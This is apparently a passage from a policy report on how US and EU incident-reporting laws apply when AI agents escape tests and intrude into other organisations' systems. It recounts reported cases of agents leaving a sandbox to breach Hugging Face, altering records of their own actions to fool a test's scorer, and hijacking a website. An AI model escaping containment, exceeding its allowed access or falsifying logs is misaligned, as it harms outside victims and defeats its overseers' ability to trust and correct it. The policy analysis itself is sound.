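| US securities rules | Companies with publicly traded shares | A cyber incident that is material to investors | Public filing, four business days after the company decides it is material | The filing itself |
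| US critical infrastructure law, CIRCIA | Operators of critical infrastructure | A substantial cyber incident | CISA, 72 hours, once the final rule is in force | No public notice |
| EU's Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | An attacker exploits a flaw in the product, or a severe incident affects its security | National response team and ENISA: 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | Affected users of the product must hear |

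### What AI developers must report

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is a death or injury that results from someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights, and the second is a death or injury that results from the developer losing control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

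An AI agent could therefore break into a company, copy its private code and cost it millions of dollars without anybody having to tell the state. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

That is clearly right for the first three categories, but the fourth is less certain. SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to bring out deceptive behaviour. ExploitGym measures hacking, so the exclusion does not apply, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that it covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. On 26 August, more than two weeks after Snow spoke, the outside reviewers described how OpenAI's agents had altered records of their own actions to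 fool the test's scorer. A lawyer could still argue that a scorer is not one of the developer's "controls or monitoring", or that the deception did not make a catastrophe much more likely. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the intrusion.

A report to California needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. If the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports, so a victim like Hugging Face could have filed one itself, though the office doesn't have to review reports from the public. From January 2027, the office must give the governor and legislature a yearly summary without names.

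A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI companies' staff. For a company with billions in revenue, an investigation would probably hurt more than the fine.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal in November. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, but both states use the same thresholds to define a catastrophe, so the shorter deadline doesn't affect incidents that fall below them. The attorney general, who enforces the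 act, set up a dedicated AI unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The insurance publisher IRMI notes that victims can't sue under the act. Illinois has passed a similar law.

The European rules come closest to covering an intrusion in which nobody is hurt. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and the Code of Practice sets deadlines for companies that have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Kodama and Chen list the deadlines as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report explaining the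 root cause within 60 days of the resolution. Meta did not sign the code, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026, just after the Hugging Face intrusion in July. It is unclear how well they cover tests, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research or prototyping before they go on the market. That might exclude the research prototype in the intrusion but not GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July. A developer could therefore have to report one agent's act but have no clear duty to report the same act by another agent in the same test.

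### The federal challenge to state laws

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, its two main methods are Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to states' federal broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so a state's reporting duties stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

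Congress was still deadlocked in August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Meanwhile, California and New York have continued to prepare for more reporting. Under SB 53, California can let developers comply with federal reporting standards instead of its own if the federal standards are at least as strict. Companies could then avoid duplicate reports but would still have a duty to report, which they would lose if Congress cancelled the state laws.

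### What victims must report

A victim's reporting duties depend on the damage and the data involved, and hardly at all on who broke in. The victim can therefore meet most of these duties without knowing that the intruder was an AI agent.

NIS2 covers incidents that cause, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. The first warning must state whether the victim suspects a malicious or unlawful act. The victim must also tell its customers, where appropriate, if the incident is likely to affect the service they receive. EU countries apply the directive through their own laws, so the details vary.

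GDPR's reporting duties apply only to breaches of personal data. If an intruder copies a list of customers, the company has 72 hours after it becomes aware of the breach to tell the regulator. If the breach puts the customers at high risk, the company must also tell them without undue delay, unless it has already removed the danger, for instance by cancelling stolen passwords. GDPR does not require a company to report the theft of a program that contains no personal data, however valuable the program is.

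The US securities rules, adopted in 2023, are the only ones in the table that lead directly to a public announcement. The four-business-day deadline starts when the company decides that the incident is material, though the company may not delay that decision unreasonably. The US attorney general can postpone the filing if it would endanger national security or public safety. Companies without publicly traded shares usually do not have to file.

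Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but operators have no duty to report under it until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version, and moved its target to May 2026. Once the rule takes effect, operators will also have to report ransom payments within 24 hours, but an AI agent that escapes from a test is unlikely to demand a ransom.

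### What software makers must report

The reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face intrusion. They apply to products already on sale as well as new ones. For an exploited flaw, the maker must submit a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The maker must also tell affected users about the flaw and how they can protect themselves.

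The duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. It is debatable whether an AI agent under test is a malicious actor. According to the act's introduction, makers need not report flaws that people find through good-faith testing meant to improve the security of the system's owner and users. That exemption fits a hired penetration tester much better than an agent that breaks into a stranger's network. A cautious software maker would report the flaw, especially since it may not know at first that the intruder was an agent being tested.

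Open-source projects have lighter duties. Under the act, a "steward" is an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software for commercial use, typically a foundation that hosts widely used projects. A steward must report exploited flaws only to the extent that it is involved in developing the software, and severe incidents only if they affect the systems it provides for that development. It cannot be fined under the act. Volunteers who contribute code without selling it have no reporting duty. This seems right for a project like myNetwork, the small GitHub program that an AI agent targeted in July. But it may also leave nobody with a duty to report an exploited flaw in a volunteer's project, unless a company has built the code into a product.

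### One intrusion under all these laws

Suppose that in February 2027 an American AI company is testing an unreleased model. An agent gets out of the test and enters a hosting platform through an unknown flaw in a commercial product that the platform runs. It copies two customers' private code and a file with the email addresses and access tokens of 5,000 users, some of them in Europe. Nobody is hurt. The platform, a large private company covered by NIS2, discovers the intruder on a Monday. Ten days later, the AI company learns that its agent was responsible.

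| Who | Whom they must tell | By when |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | California and New York | No duty on these facts, unless the agent also deceived the company in a way that made a catastrophe more likely |
| AI company | European AI Office | Five days, if the rules cover an unreleased model and the breach counts as serious |
| AI company | The platform | No reporting law requires it |
| Platform | European cyber authority | 24 hours for a warning and 72 for a fuller report, if the incident is significant |
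| Platform | European data protection authority | 72 hours, unless the stolen file is unlikely to put users at risk |
| Platform | CISA | 72 hours, if CIRCIA's final rule is in force and covers the platform |
| Platform | European users in the stolen file | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |
| Platform | The two customers whose code the agent copied | No reporting law clearly requires it |
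| Platform | The software maker | No reporting law requires it |
| Software maker | European response team and ENISA | 24 hours after it learns of the exploitation, if the agent counts as a malicious actor |
| Software maker | Other hosts that run the same product | On the same condition, after it learns of the exploitation, if they are affected |
| Anyone | Hosts that run different software | No reporting law requires it |

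The platform has the most reporting duties, although it knows the least about the intruder. It must send its first reports during the same three days it is trying to remove the agent. The AI company has the agent's instructions and transcripts, but it may have to report only to a European office, or possibly to no one.

If the platform cancels the stolen tokens on Monday afternoon, it may not have to tell its European users anything. California requires hacked companies to notify residents within 30 days if certain kinds of data are stolen. The list of covered data includes an email address together with a password but doesn't mention access tokens. The two customers who lost their code would have to rely on their contracts or the platform's goodwill.

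The last row of the table probably shows the biggest gap. An agent looking for a test's answers could target a host regardless of the software it runs. Only the software maker has a duty that could lead it to notify other hosts, and its notice would be about the flaw. Those hosts would learn that they should install an update, but not that an agent had been searching hosting platforms for test solutions.

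The software maker's duty to report also depends on someone telling it about the flaw. Neither the platform nor the AI company is required to tell it, though both have good reason to want the flaw fixed, and OpenAI did report the July flaws to JFrog.

### Proposals to close the gaps

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for "mandatory disclosure of security incidents" the day after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026). He also called for mandatory independent safety testing. He made the disclosure demand in a social media post, which left open which incidents would count and who would have to be told.

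On 10 August, Casar and dozens of other members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their incidents. Both replied, but the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) called OpenAI's answer insufficient because it did not include the logs the members had requested. Unlike a letter from members of Congress, a reporting law could force a company to hand over records, though it would need to specify which ones.

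Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, also wanted the law to force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. The best evidence for such a requirement came in September, when Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not made the incident public, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover it either.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or testing, and to behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The change would clearly cover the intrusion at Hugging Face, but it might not cover the near miss of 5 July on OpenAI's own network, because no outsider's information appeared to be at risk.

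*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a broader definition of an incident that includes near misses. A law based on this definition would cover what happened on 5 July. It would also lead to many more reports, so California's emergency office would need staff who can identify the important ones.

California has since begun to reconsider its law. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations to expand incident reporting, require independent testing, and let the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. In early December, Newsom was planning an executive order so that agencies could prepare for such laws before they pass, according to *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (KQED, 2026).

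The most specific bill is Assembly Bill 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in December. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that the bill would lower the threshold for a catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. The bill's other main reporting change would require companies to disclose incidents in which they lose control of a model. That requirement would have covered the Hugging Face incident, which the lower threshold alone would not have, because nobody was hurt. The legislature can take up the bill in January.

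Other proposals concern what governments do with the reports. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) want California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and they identify sorting those reports as one of the choices that will shape how well the law works. Both ideas would help officials see a pattern across several companies, but a hosting platform would get a warning only if the officials passed it on.

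### The case against more mandatory reports

In 2023, the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, across 22 agencies. Another form can take a small security team away from responding to the intrusion. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 that companies file their NIS2, GDPR and several other reports through a single portal. The reporting burden is a stronger objection for victims than for AI developers, who have few reporting duties and far more staff. California and New York also ask developers for the same four pieces of information, so a second report should take minutes.

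A short deadline could also push companies to name a culprit too early. Hugging Face at first guessed wrongly about the model behind its intrusion. If the law had required a answer within 72 hours, the company might have sent investigators to the wrong developer. But a law can require companies to report the effects first and let them answer "unknown" to the other questions. California lets developers amend their reports, and Europe's Code of Practice calls for regular updates.

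The most serious objection to reporting duties is that they can help attackers. A report can reveal a flaw or alert an intruder, and criminals can use the reporting deadline as a threat. In November 2023, a ransomware gang complained to the US securities regulator that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had not disclosed the gang's attack.

Confidential reports carry some of the same danger. Before the EU passed the Cyber Resilience Act, dozens of security specialists warned in an open letter that the 24-hour rule would give governments a running list of unpatched flaws, which spies could misuse and hackers could steal. The final act lets national response teams delay passing on a report for security reasons, and the first warning needs little technical detail. These provisions reduce the risk, but a skilled attacker who learns only the name of a product still knows where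 to look.

These objections apply mainly to reports that are public, very detailed or addressed to many authorities. They are much weaker against a simple duty for an AI developer to tell an organisation privately, within a day or so of finding out, that the developer's model has been inside its systems. The developer would already know whose model it was, and the warning would go to the party that most needs it. The warning could leave out how the agent got in until both sides had a secure way to discuss it. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all contacted victims without such a law, but a company that fears a lawsuit may not, and the victim might then never find out. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed anything.
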